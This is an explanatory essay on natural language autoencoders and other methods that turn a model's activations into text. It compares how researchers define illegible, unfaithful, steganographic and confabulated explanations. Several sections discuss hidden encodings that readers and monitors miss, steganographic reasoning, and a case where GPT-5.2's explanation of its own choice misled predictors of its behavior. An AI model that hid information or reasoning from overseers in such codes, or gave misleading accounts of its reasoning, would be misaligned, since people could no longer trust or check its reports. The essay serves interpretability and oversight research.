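# Illegible or unfaithful? Defining two ways an explanation of a model's internals can fail

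## What is an explanation of a model's internals, and how can it fail?

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer, it stores the state of its computation for each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Interpretability is the field that tries to find out what internal states like these contain. Some of its newer methods train a language model to describe an activation in ordinary text, and this description is called an explanation.

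An explanation of a model's internals can fail because people can't understand it or because it is wrong. Suppose a model reads a passage about a dog, and a researcher gives the activation at the last word to two systems that describe activations. One returns a garbled string such as "ith ;; dorv 77 barkel ith". A companion program can rebuild the activation almost perfectly from that string, so the string must contain the information, but no person can read it. The other system returns a sentence that anyone can read but that is wrong, "The passage describes a cat asleep on a windowsill."

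The garbled string is illegible because it carries information that an ordinary reading does not recover. An ordinary reading is what a competent reader of the language takes a text to say, without knowing any code that the models may share. The cat sentence is unfaithful because, on an ordinary reading, it says something false about the model's internal state. Researchers also use both words in other senses, and they do not all distinguish between them in the same way. In practice, the garbled string probably does less harm, because a user who sees it knows that they have learned nothing, while the cat sentence may leave a user with a false belief and no reason to doubt it.

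The mismatch between the cat sentence and the passage is strong evidence that the sentence is false, but not proof, because the sentence is supposed to describe the activation rather than the passage. If the model had mistaken the dog for a cat, the sentence would describe the activation correctly even though it is wrong about the passage. A sentence about a dog can also be correct about the passage but describe nothing that the model represents at that layer.

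### Why anyone wants activations in words

The explainer *J-Space* says that a single activation usually consists of several thousand numbers and describes how they are produced. Each token starts as an embedding, the list of numbers that stands for that token in the model's vocabulary. Each layer in turn adds updates to it, and a mechanism called attention moves information between positions in the text. By the middle of the network, the activation at the word "dog" can therefore hold much more than the word itself, such as the topic of the passage, the tone, a guess about the author, or a plan for what comes next.

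Researchers could inspect activations before anyone trained a model to describe them. The logit lens converts an activation into scores for the tokens in the model's vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder breaks it into a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and a person or another model then has to work out what each direction stands for, typically by looking at the inputs that activate it most. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), in which Claude's developer Anthropic announced its own method, says that the outputs of such tools are still complex objects that only trained researchers can interpret. People can read a sentence without that training. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) similarly says that verbal explanations could let people inspect what a model encodes without reasoning about high-dimensional numbers, but adds that the explanations can still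 be incomplete or factually inaccurate.

Safety is also a reason to explain a model's internals. A model may represent something that never appears in its output, such as the possibility that it is being tested, and auditors would like to read this directly from the internals.

Nobody has a set of activations labeled with correct descriptions. One family of methods, activation oracles, works around this by training a model to answer questions about an activation in cases where researchers already know the answer, for instance because they planted it in an earlier instruction to the model that produced the activation. These cases are narrow, and the oracle has to generalize from them to everything else.

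### The round trip

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of models, which they call a natural language autoencoder (NLA), without needing correct descriptions of activations. One model turns an activation into text, and the other turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation resembles the original. Chalnev independently arrived at a closely related design in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had already proposed a similar architecture in 2023, under the name Consistency Lens.

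The model under study, called the target model, stays unchanged throughout. It reads text, and the researchers record its activations at one layer, somewhere past the middle of the network.

The activation verbalizer, a language model with the same architecture as the target, writes the explanation. A fixed prompt instructs it to act as a meticulous AI researcher and describe the content of a vector (a list of numbers) in four or five snippets of text. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the system replaces that token's embedding with the activation, scaled by a constant, so the activation enters the verbalizer where a word normally would. The explanation can be up to about 500 tokens long. The verbalizer is not given the passage that the target model was processing.

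The activation reconstructor turns the explanation back into an activation. It too has the target's architecture, but only up to the layer the activation came from, so for a layer-20 activation it has only the first 20 layers. The later layers aren't needed because they played no part in producing the original activation. The reconstructor reads the explanation inside a short fixed prompt, and the system takes its layer-20 state at the last token of that prompt. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the state of a network that has just read a description lies in a different region from the state of a network that was reading the passage itself. A learned affine map (multiply by a fixed matrix, add a fixed vector) therefore converts the first kind of state into the second.

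Only text passes between the two halves, so the explanation must be the source of anything the reconstructor gets right about a particular activation beyond what it could predict about activations in general.

### Scoring a reconstruction

The quantity that training tries to make small is the average squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

Here h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's explanation of it, and AR(z) is the reconstructor's output for that explanation. The squared double bars mean that we subtract the two lists number by number, square the differences and add them up. E is the average over many activations and over the explanations the verbalizer might write for each. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 beforehand.

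A raw squared distance is hard to interpret, so they report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with the error of a lazy system that always returns the average activation h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

An invented example shows how the FVE behaves. Suppose there are only two activations, each with two entries instead of several thousand. The dog passage gives (1, 0) and a passage about a cat gives (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 from it. Suppose the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.2) for the dog, an error of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and (0.4, 0.8) for the cat, an error of 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. The average error is 0.14, so the FVE is 1 − 0.14/0.5 = 0.72. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned (0.5, 0.5) would score 0. One that swapped the two, returning (0, 1) for the dog and (1, 0) for the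 cat, would have an error of 2 each time and score 1 − 2/0.5 = −3.

This calculation uses only activations, so it doesn't compare the explanation with the passage or with what a reader would take the explanation to mean.

### Why the two halves learn differently

Training the reconstructor is ordinary regression. Each example pairs a text with the activation the reconstructor should produce from it. Because the reconstructor's output changes smoothly with its weights, we can use calculus to find which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error.

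This does not work for the verbalizer, because its weights affect the error only through a choice of words. A small change in a weight might raise the probability of writing "dog" from 0.30 to 0.31, but the text either contains the word or does not, so the error cannot be passed back through it. Chalnev tried a known workaround, a smooth approximation to the choice of words, but had not got it to work when he wrote.

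Both projects therefore use reinforcement learning, scoring the texts that the verbalizer writes and training it to make high-scoring ones more probable. The score is the reconstruction error with its sign reversed (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the logarithm of the error, though they do not think this is strictly necessary). For the NLAs they released for open models, they used an algorithm that samples a group of explanations for the same activation and compares each one's score with the rest of the group's. Suppose four explanations of the dog activation lead to errors of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. Without the logarithm, the average error is 0.5, so training makes the explanations with errors of 0.4 and 0.1 more likely and the other two less likely.

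Within a single training step, the reconstructor is a fixed test of the verbalizer's texts, but over thousands of steps the two adapt to each other. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, treats this arrangement as a signalling game, an idea described by the philosopher David Lewis. A speaker sees something and sends a signal, a listener acts on the signal, and both gain when the action fits what the speaker saw. On Lewis's account, a signal means whatever the pair has settled on. A verbalizer and a reconstructor could settle on English, but they could also settle on a convention that no third party knows.

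### The warm start

The verbalizer produces nonsense at first because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found training unstable when both halves started as untrained copies of the target model, so they begin with a supervised warm start that trains each half to do its task roughly.

They take snippets of text, cut each off at a random point, and record the target model's activation at the last remaining token. Claude Opus 4.5 then summarizes each truncated snippet. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. At the end of this stage, before any reinforcement learning, the FVE is typically about 0.3 to 0.4.

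The prompt for these summaries tells Claude that a language model has to predict what follows the snippet, and asks for the four or five most important features the model would use, rather than for an ordinary summary. It tells Claude to concentrate on what the model must be "thinking about" where the text ends. In the paper's example, the snippet comes from an account of a purge at the Korean court in 1519 and breaks off in the middle of a name, at "Annals of the Jos". Claude replies that the name of the Joseon dynasty needs completing, that the story is moving on to a cabinet meeting the following day, and that the text is written in the style of a formal chronicle.

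All of that is sensible, but Claude guessed it from the text without seeing an activation. The verbalizer therefore first learns to write statements that are true of the text (some authors would call them plausible) but are phrased as statements about what a model has in mind. For many activations the difference may be slight, since a model that is about to complete "Joseon" presumably does represent something about the Joseon dynasty. But the warm start cannot separate the cases where Claude guessed right about the model from those where it was right only about the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness", that it brings unknown biases into the explanations, and that they did not study the matter carefully. Their main precaution was to use mostly ordinary documents for the summaries and few chat transcripts, since raw text contains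 no assistant character whose thoughts Claude might imagine.

The warm start goes on shaping the explanations after it ends. Claude's summaries come as short paragraphs with topic headings, and the verbalizer keeps to that format throughout reinforcement learning. A penalty holds it there. At each step, training compares the verbalizer's current probabilities for the next token with those of the warm-started verbalizer and subtracts from the reward as the two drift apart. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online book on the training of language models, defines as

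D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P is the current distribution, Q the reference distribution, and the sum runs over the possible tokens x. The divergence is zero when the two agree. Suppose the warm-started verbalizer would write "dog" at some point with probability 0.5 and the fragment "ith" with probability 0.001. Raising "dog" to 0.6 contributes about 0.1 to the sum (with natural logarithms). Raising "ith" to 0.5 contributes about 3.1. A drift into gibberish is therefore expensive, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the penalty preserves the fluency of the explanations.

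It protects much less against the cat sentence, because it compares the explanation with what the warm-started verbalizer would have written for the same activation, right or wrong. If that verbalizer already gave "cat" a fair probability when shown the dog activation, writing "cat" incurs almost no penalty.

The reconstruction score rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps. The NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, about twice what the warm start alone achieves. Smaller open models give similar figures. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on sixteen high-end GPUs. The model card *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* lists an FVE of 0.752 for an NLA that reads layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, measured on the same kind of data it was trained on.

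### What a good score leaves open

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out the central difficulty directly below their definition of the loss. Nothing in the objective requires an explanation to be human-readable, or even to be related in meaning to the content of the activation.

In the two-number example, suppose the verbalizer writes "ith" for the dog activation and "dorv" for the cat activation, and the reconstructor learns to map "ith" to (1, 0) and "dorv" to (0, 1). The error is zero and the FVE is 1. The FVE is also 1 if the verbalizer writes "a cat" for the dog and "a dog" for the cat and the reconstructor learns that swapped vocabulary, or if both use the words in their ordinary sense. The FVE therefore cannot distinguish an accurate description from a private code or a consistent falsehood. Šekrst and Geld make the general point that a successful reconstruction shows that the explanation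 contains enough information to identify the activation, which it can do without describing the activation correctly.

The private code has appeared in practice. In early experiments without the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some NLA training runs degenerate into garbled text while the FVE, the only measure that training was optimizing, went up. The explanations became useless to a human reader, so the team introduced the warm start. They have not seen the same collapse since, but they think reinforcement learning would likely end in a hidden encoding (information that a text carries in some way other than its ordinary meaning) eventually if pushed hard enough.

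The objective also allows plain copying. A verbalizer that could recover the passage from the activation might write it out, and the reconstructor, which is most of the same network, would then produce a state close to the original. Chalnev thinks the method strongly encourages this, because it rewards any text that puts the reconstructor into a similar state, whatever the text means. The copy would be readable and accurate about the passage, but an auditor who had read the passage would learn nothing new from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find partial copying, where explanations quote sentences from the passage. Complete copying is impossible in their setup because explanations are limited to about 500 tokens and the training activations come from longer contexts.

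Clear but inaccurate descriptions are also common. Chalnev gave his system a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob. For the activation at the word "She", the description had a girl called Sarah giving away marbles. It kept the general structure, in which a female character gives countable objects to somebody, but got the name and the objects wrong. His descriptions were still specific enough to work as labels. When he turned 1,000 of them back into activations, the nearest original activation was the correct one 95.7% of the time. He took this as confirmation that the round trip from activation to description and back works, but explicitly not as evidence that the descriptions are good.

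Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and generated an explanation of the model's activation at the line break. The explanation described a comic verse about a rabbit, and the model ended the next line with "rabbit". When the researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the explanation to their mouse equivalents, and pushed the activation in the direction of that edit, the model ended the line with "mouse" or "house" in roughly half the attempts. So the explanation was at least partly right about what the model was preparing to write. But it also quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer" as if it were in the prompt, which contained nothing like it. That quotation is a confabulation, meaning a specific, readable claim that is false or has no basis in what it is supposed to explain.

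Anthropic says that such inventions about the passage are easy to catch by checking the original text, but that the same problem could extend to claims about the model's reasoning, which can't be checked this way. The researchers tested the rabbit claim independently because they thought of an experiment for it, but most sentences in most explanations get no independent test.

The reconstruction score still has some value. During training, the explanations became more informative on five prediction tasks that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues set up, where they could work out beforehand what an activation should contain. Some of the gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's rise from 83% to 86% on a classification task. Meanwhile, the writing got steadily worse, and the rate of false claims about the passage started out substantial and stayed roughly flat.

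## What do researchers mean by "illegible" and "unfaithful"?

As NLA training went on, reconstruction improved, the writing got worse and false claims stayed about as common. The explanations could be called less faithful, less legible or both, depending on which published definition is used. Researchers also use "plausible", "confabulation" and "steganography" in more than one sense, sometimes within a single paper.

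### Faithful to the model's reasoning

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, trace the idea of a faithful explanation back to 1985. They discuss explanations of a model's decisions, such as a list of the words that led a classifier to label a film review negative. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the decision, and plausible if it convinces people.

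Either property can occur without the other. Suppose developers train a text generator on explanations that people wrote and attach it to a classifier. The generator's explanations will probably sound right, but nothing makes them match how the classifier reached its decision. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes it for the model's reasoning.

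They therefore want to keep human judgment out of tests of faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also exclude comparisons with answers that people have labeled as correct, because an explanation of a mistaken decision should describe how the model went wrong.

They also don't accept that an explanation is faithful just because it helps its users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the explanations that highlight content words more because they look better, and so would make better decisions, even though the highlights never reflect what mattered to the classifier.

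Jacovi and Goldberg also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and critics who look for such an input will usually find one. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given range of inputs. They leave how to measure this as an open problem.

This definition does not fully fit NLAs. An activation is one intermediate state in a process, so a description can be right about the state and still leave out how the model used it. Denamganaï therefore separates truths about the input, the hidden state and the whole process, such as what the model plans or intends. Only truths about the input can be checked without already knowing what information the model has.

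### Faithful if it helps an observer predict

Researchers can observe a model's behavior but not, directly, its reasoning. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the principle that reading a faithful explanation should make people better at predicting what the model will do with similar inputs. The paper applies this principle to the explanations that language models give for their own answers.

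In one of their tasks, a model reads a patient's profile, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question and answer, along with the profile of a similar patient who differs in at most two recorded features. It predicts the first model's answer for the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

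NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

Here A_with and A_without are the predictor's accuracy with and without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the NSG is 0.05/0.20 = 0.25, so the explanation delivered a quarter of the possible improvement. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no improvement, and a negative score means the explanation made the predictor less accurate.

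Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, Mayne and colleagues found gains of 11% to 37%, but also some explanations that misled every predictor. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 faced a moral dilemma in which a vehicle would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve. Its first explanation was readable, but anyone who relied on it would have predicted that the model would go straight on again.

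Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to user performance applies only partly here. The users they imagined were judging whether the classifier was right, whereas Mayne and colleagues' predictors have to work out what the model will do. Jacovi and Goldberg list a version of this exercise, with people as the predictors, among the existing tests of faithfulness. But an explanation can also improve predictions through correlation alone. Suppose a model relies on cholesterol but its explanation gives age as the reason. The explanation may still help a predictor if older patients in the data tend to have higher cholesterol.

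Mayne and colleagues have some evidence that a model's explanations offer more than sensible-sounding reasons. Explanations from other models that had given the same answers helped the predictors less than the model's own did, even when the other models were stronger. A model's own explanation therefore seems to contain some information specific to that model, but this doesn't show that it describes how the model reasoned.

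The NSG also depends on which models do the predicting. Mayne and colleagues average it over five language models. A garbled explanation that none of the models could decode would score about 0, the same as a clear explanation with nothing useful in it. If they could decode it, it might score well even if no person could read it.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, use a similar test on NLAs. They give a judge model only the explanation, and one of its tasks is to predict whether the target model will answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification. They call this utility, while the other paper would call much the same thing faithfulness.

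### Faithful if interventions bear it out

A more direct test is to change part of the model's internals or input and check whether the effect matches what the explanation implies. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of faithfulness on such interventions. The paper comes from Guide Labs, a company that built interpretability requirements into the training of its eight-billion-parameter language model, Steerling-8B. The definition applies to attributions, which are lists of scores for how much each input token or concept contributed to an output. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions, agreement and validity.

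Agreement means that the scores predict the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out:

|Δℓ − Δℓ̂| ≤ ξ

Here ℓ is the logit, the raw score the model gives to a possible output token. Δℓ is the change researchers observe in the logit, Δℓ̂ is the change the attribution implies, and ξ is the error they will tolerate. Suppose an attribution assigns the word "dog" a contribution of 2.0 to the logit for "barked". Researchers mask "dog" and the logit falls by 1.9. With a tolerance of 0.2, the attribution passes, but it would have failed if the logit had fallen by only 0.5.

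Validity means that the model's training covered interventions of this kind. If a model's training included no masked words, its response to one may show only how it handles unfamiliar input. Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked tokens, so its training included many of them.

For Madsen and colleagues, it is not enough that an activation contains information. A probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) might correctly detect that a passage is about a dog even if the model never uses that information. Šekrst and Geld also care about what an activation does. They use "descriptive faithfulness" for what the NLA reconstruction test does not check, and they consider a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues a better standard. In that experiment, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced an internal feature associated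 with Texas with one associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". If "Texas" had been the wrong description of the feature, the swap should have failed. Šekrst and Geld concede that the features came from a substitute model trained to imitate Claude, so the check was only partly independent.

Agreement and validity apply to numbers, so Madsen and colleagues add conditions for verbal descriptions. They define a concept as a variable inside the model paired with a description people can read. Semantic faithfulness requires that each description match what its variable encodes, and that the described variables together account for enough of the model's prediction. They give the example of a variable labeled "sports" that also encodes information about gender. The attribution may correctly predict the effect of changing this variable, but the label is incomplete. They call this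 concept leakage and count it as a failure of semantic faithfulness.

The problem, though, is that the reader doesn't learn about the extra information, not that the label "sports" is false. Researchers working on NLAs would be more likely to discuss this as hidden information. Concept leakage differs from a hidden encoding in that the extra information is in the model's variable rather than in the text.

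### Faithful claim by claim

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, applies the word to individual claims rather than whole explanations. A claim is faithful if it is true of the activation and grounded in it. Grounding is a matter of whether the reconstruction depends on the claim, and Dingeto measures it by flipping the claim to a false alternative while changing as little else as possible:

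Δr(c) = r(z) − r(z¬c)

Here z is the explanation and z¬c is the same explanation with claim c flipped. The score r measures how closely the rebuilt activation resembles the original, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The claim is grounded if flipping it lowers r by more than a chosen threshold.

Suppose an explanation mentions "a brown dog" and has an r of 0.80. Changing "dog" to "cat" lowers r to 0.55, while changing "brown" to "white" lowers it only to 0.79. With a threshold of 0.05 for the drop in r, "dog" is grounded and "brown" is not, even if the dog in the passage is brown.

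A claim can also be grounded but false. In the earlier example of swapped vocabulary, "cat" stands for a dog, so changing the word would spoil the reconstruction. Dingeto calls such wording a co-adapted private code if a reconstructor trained separately from the pair does not depend on it in the same way. A private code in this sense is readable but false English. The garbled dog string from earlier would be a private code in the everyday sense, but it contains no claim to flip.

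Dingeto's definition of faithfulness explicitly does not require an explanation to describe what the model goes on to compute. A true, grounded claim about information that the model never uses is therefore faithful by this definition, but it would not satisfy Šekrst and Geld. Dingeto also departs from the definition when sorting claims by truth and grounding. The definition requires a claim to be true of the activation, but the sorting tests whether it is true of the source passage. The two standards give different results whenever the model has misread the passage.

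An account can also be true only because it is vague. Denamganaï notes that "the model is processing text" is true of every activation, so a system judged only on truth could succeed by always giving that account. Denamganaï therefore measures informativeness separately, as I(c) = −log μ(c), where μ(c) is the share of activations that an account is true of. "The model is processing text" scores 0, while an account that is true of one activation in a thousand scores about 6.9 (with natural logarithms).

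### What "legible" can mean

Researchers have put less effort into defining legibility. In work on NLAs, it can mean that a text is well written, that a person can understand it, or that it carries no information beyond its overt meaning.

Lek and colleagues measure writing quality with a writing judge, a language model that is given only the explanation and counts defects in clarity, coherence and economy. A second judge compares the explanation's claims with the source passage. In one example, the passage says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the NLA's explanation gives his real name first as Kristopher Ellis and later as Tracy Ellzell. The second judge marked the names as contradicted by the passage, and the writing judge marked them as contradicting each other. If the explanation had used Kristopher Ellis throughout, the name would still have been wrong, but the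 writing judge would have had no such contradiction to mark.

People can understand an explanation even if its prose is repetitive and clumsy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues seem to mean "understandable" in this sense when they write that translating activations into language would make a model's state "directly legible". Jacovi and Goldberg call this property readability and list it separately from plausibility and faithfulness.

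A clear, well-written text can also carry information that readers miss. Suppose a verbalizer writes "The passage describes a dog" when the dog is friendly and "The passage is about a dog" when it is dangerous, and the reconstructor has learned the difference. Both sentences are clear and true, but a reader who doesn't know the convention can't tell whether the dog is dangerous. If "illegible" means carrying information that an ordinary reader would miss, both these sentences and the garbled string are illegible. A badly written paragraph is still legible in this sense if readers can get everything from it that the reconstructor can.

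Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use "legibility" more broadly. They list steganography, declining writing quality and confabulation as properties that degrade the legibility of explanations. By that list, the sentence about a cat asleep on a windowsill has a legibility problem even though anyone can read it. Later in the paper, they distinguish reliability (telling real claims from hallucinated ones) from legibility (parsing the output), which would make the cat sentence a reliability problem instead. The earlier list may be loose wording, but a reader who relies on it would classify a false claim as a failure of legibility.

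### Two senses of steganography

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also use "steganography" in two ways. When they evaluate their explanations, it means that the text communicates information beyond its overt meaning, which they test for by rewriting the text. When they discuss how training could go wrong, it means that the verbalizer produces "uninterpretable token sequences" that the reconstructor can still turn back into the activation.

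The garbled string fits both descriptions, but the two dog sentences fit only the first. A glance at the explanations can rule out garbled text, but not a subtle code in which the choice between "describes" and "is about" carries hidden meaning. The evidence against such a code has to come from the rewriting tests.

In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) draw finer distinctions about chains of thought, the working that a language model writes out before its answer. In an unfaithful chain of thought, the displayed reasoning does not correspond to the real reasoning. In steganographic messaging, a model hides a known piece of information inside other text but does no computing there. In steganographic reasoning, the model works through one problem in text that appears to be about another. Encoded reasoning is illegible,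 but the model does not try to make it look innocent. Schulz and colleagues note that other researchers have also called encoded reasoning steganographic.

In this vocabulary, the two dog sentences are an example of steganographic messaging. The garbled string is an openly encoded message, a combination that Schulz and colleagues have no name for. It isn't steganography, because it doesn't look innocent, and it isn't encoded reasoning, because it only passes on the contents of an activation and no model uses it to work anything out.

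### "Plausible" and "confabulation"

Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausible" to mean convincing to people. Sun (2026) cites them in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* but defines plausibility as appearing coherent and understandable, which is closer to legibility. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their explanations are "plausible given the context of an activation", which seems to mean the explanations fit the passage. But in their abstract they write that the explanations "read as plausible interpretations of model internals", which is closer to Jacovi and Goldberg's sense.

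Lek and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Zhang and Turner, in which the plausibility of NLA claims declined during training. They cite it while discussing confabulation, which suggests that plausibility here means whether claims are correct rather than whether they are persuasive.

The cat sentence is plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because it may well convince someone who has not read the passage about the dog, but it is not plausible given the passage. When NLA researchers call an explanation plausible, they may mean only that it is true of the text.

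The meaning of "confabulation" varies similarly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure it by counting false claims about the passage. Lek and colleagues also count claims that the passage doesn't support. Denamganaï uses the term for details that are untrue of the activation. If the model mistook the dog for a cat, the word "cat" is a confabulation by the first two definitions but accurate by Denamganaï's.

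The table applies the main definitions to the garbled string and the cat sentence, assuming that the model correctly represented a dog and that each text is the kind of explanation the definition covers.

| Definition | What it judges | Standard | Reader | Garbled string | Cat sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, Jacovi and Goldberg | An explanation of a decision | The model's actual reasoning, by degree | None (human judgment excluded) | Undecided, since readability is separate | Unfaithful |
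| Plausibility, Jacovi and Goldberg | An explanation of a decision | Whether it convinces | People | Implausible | Plausible to someone who has not seen the passage |
| Faithfulness, Mayne and colleagues | A model's explanation of its own answer | Better predictions of the model's behavior | Five language models | No gain unless they can decode it | Unfaithful if it gives no help or misleads |
| Agreement and validity, Madsen and colleagues | Numerical scores | Effects of interventions that training covered | None | Not covered | Not covered |
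| Semantic faithfulness, Madsen and colleagues | A description of a variable | What the variable encodes | People | Unfaithful | Unfaithful |
| Descriptive faithfulness, Šekrst and Geld | An explanation of an activation | What the activation does | None (tested by intervention) | Identifies the activation without describing it | Unfaithful |
| Claim-level faithfulness, Dingeto | A single claim | Truth about the activation, plus grounding | The reconstructor, for grounding | No claim to judge | Unfaithful, even if grounded |
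| Writing quality, Lek and colleagues | The text alone | Clarity, coherence and economy | A judge model | Defective | No defect |
| Source support, Lek and colleagues | Each claim | The passage | A judge model that sees the passage | No claim to judge | Contradicted |
| Steganography as extra information, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | The text | Information beyond the overt meaning | The reconstructor, before and after rewriting | Steganographic | Only if "cat" serves as a code |
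| Steganography as uninterpretable text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | The text | Unreadable but still reconstructable | People and the reconstructor | Steganographic | Not steganographic |
| Steganographic messaging, Schulz and colleagues | Text with a hidden message | Whether it looks innocent | An onlooker | Not steganographic, since nothing disguises it | Only if "cat" serves as a code |
| Legibility in the broad list, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | An explanation | No steganography, poor writing or confabulation | Varies by property | Less legible | Less legible |

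## Are illegibility and unfaithfulness two failures or one?

Most definitions in the table separate the garbled string from the cat sentence, but the last one gives them the same fault. People who discuss NLAs are similarly divided, with some treating unreadable text and false text as separate failures and others as two forms of one failure. Some evidence also suggests that a single text can have both faults. Whether they are one failure or two affects what researchers should fix, because a remedy for unreadable text might not correct false text.

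### The case for separate failures

A string like "ith ;; dorv 77 barkel ith" makes no claim, so nothing about the activation could show it to be false. The cat sentence makes a definite claim that is wrong. On this view, a text has to be readable before anyone can ask whether it is true, so no text can be both illegible and unfaithful.

Denamganaï also treats private conventions and confabulation as separate failures. In the released NLA that Denamganaï studied, a rewriting test showed little sign of private conventions, but the explanations were still poor at separating true claims from false ones.

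The remedies may differ too. In the Hacker News discussion of Anthropic's announcement, a commenter called phire suggested adding a third language model to the training loop, to reorder and reword each explanation at random before the reconstructor reads it. Any code that depended on exact wording would stop working, so phire expected the pair to fall back on readable text. Another commenter, dontlikeyoueith, replied that readable text might still not correspond to what the model is thinking, as in Opposite Day, a children's game in which players say the reverse of what they mean. The reply seems right, because a rewording model might turn "a cat asleep on a windowsill" into "a sleeping cat by the window", but a reconstructor that had learned to read "cat" as dog would still reconstruct the original correctly.

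Opposite Day is a difficult case for the strict version of this view, though. A text written that way is readable and false, but it is also in code, so a reader who doesn't know the rule misses the information it encodes.

### The case for one failure

In the same Hacker News discussion, a commenter called comex described gibberish and false English as two results of the same drift. Training could lead the pair to a made-up language, which might look like nonsense or might look like English but use words in ways unrelated to their normal meanings.

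Comex was describing how training could go wrong, but we can turn the idea into a definition. An explanation is for a reader, so it fails whenever an ordinary reading of it differs from the information the text encodes. The garbled string and the cat sentence would then have the same fault, because a reader of either one doesn't learn about the dog.

A shared cause might seem to support this view. The LessWrong post *Why wouldn’t the analytical optimum of Natural Language Autoencoders just be regurgitating* attributes both steganography and confabulation to the verbalizer's reinforcement learning. It suggests that this training makes the verbalizer clever enough to invent codes, and also to guess the model's thoughts from shallow patterns instead of checking them. The post reports no experiment, but it proposes training on the best of several sampled explanations instead, in the hope that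 the verbalizer would mostly memorize a vocabulary, as someone does when learning a foreign language.

The evidence for a shared cause is mixed. The runs that collapsed into garbled text did so during reinforcement learning, which fits the post's account. But the rate of false claims about the passage stayed roughly flat during that training, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take as a sign that reinforcement learning probably doesn't directly encourage confabulation. Even a proven common cause wouldn't make illegibility and unfaithfulness one failure, since they could still need different fixes.

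More seriously, the single-failure view ignores that only the cat sentence leaves the reader with a false belief.

### An illustration with four activations

An invented example makes this difference measurable. Suppose a model reads passages about a dog, a cat, a horse or a sheep, each equally often, and that its activations are the four unit vectors:

- dog: e1 = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- cat: e2 = (0, 1, 0, 0)
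- horse: e3 = (0, 0, 1, 0)
- sheep: e4 = (0, 0, 0, 1)

Their average is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). The squared distance from each activation to this average is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, so the variance is 3/4.

An honest verbalizer names the right animal each time. A garbled one writes "ith", "dorv", "barkel" and "umf". A swapped one writes "cat" for the dog, "horse" for the cat, "sheep" for the horse and "dog" for the sheep. In all three cases, each activation has its own text, so a reconstructor trained alongside the verbalizer can learn which text goes with which activation and return every activation exactly, for an FVE of 1. By the standard in Anthropic's announcement, an explanation is good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction, so the three verbalizers are equally good.

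We can also give the same texts to a reader who knows English but has never seen the verbalizer's output. This reader takes "dog" to mean e1, "cat" to mean e2 and so on, and guesses the average when a text means nothing to them. The honest texts lead to no error, so the FVE is 1. The garbled texts lead to a squared error of 3/4 every time, so the FVE is 0. With the swapped texts, the reader always picks the wrong unit vector, which lies at a squared distance of 2 from the right one, so the FVE is 1 − 2/(3/4) ≈ −1.67.

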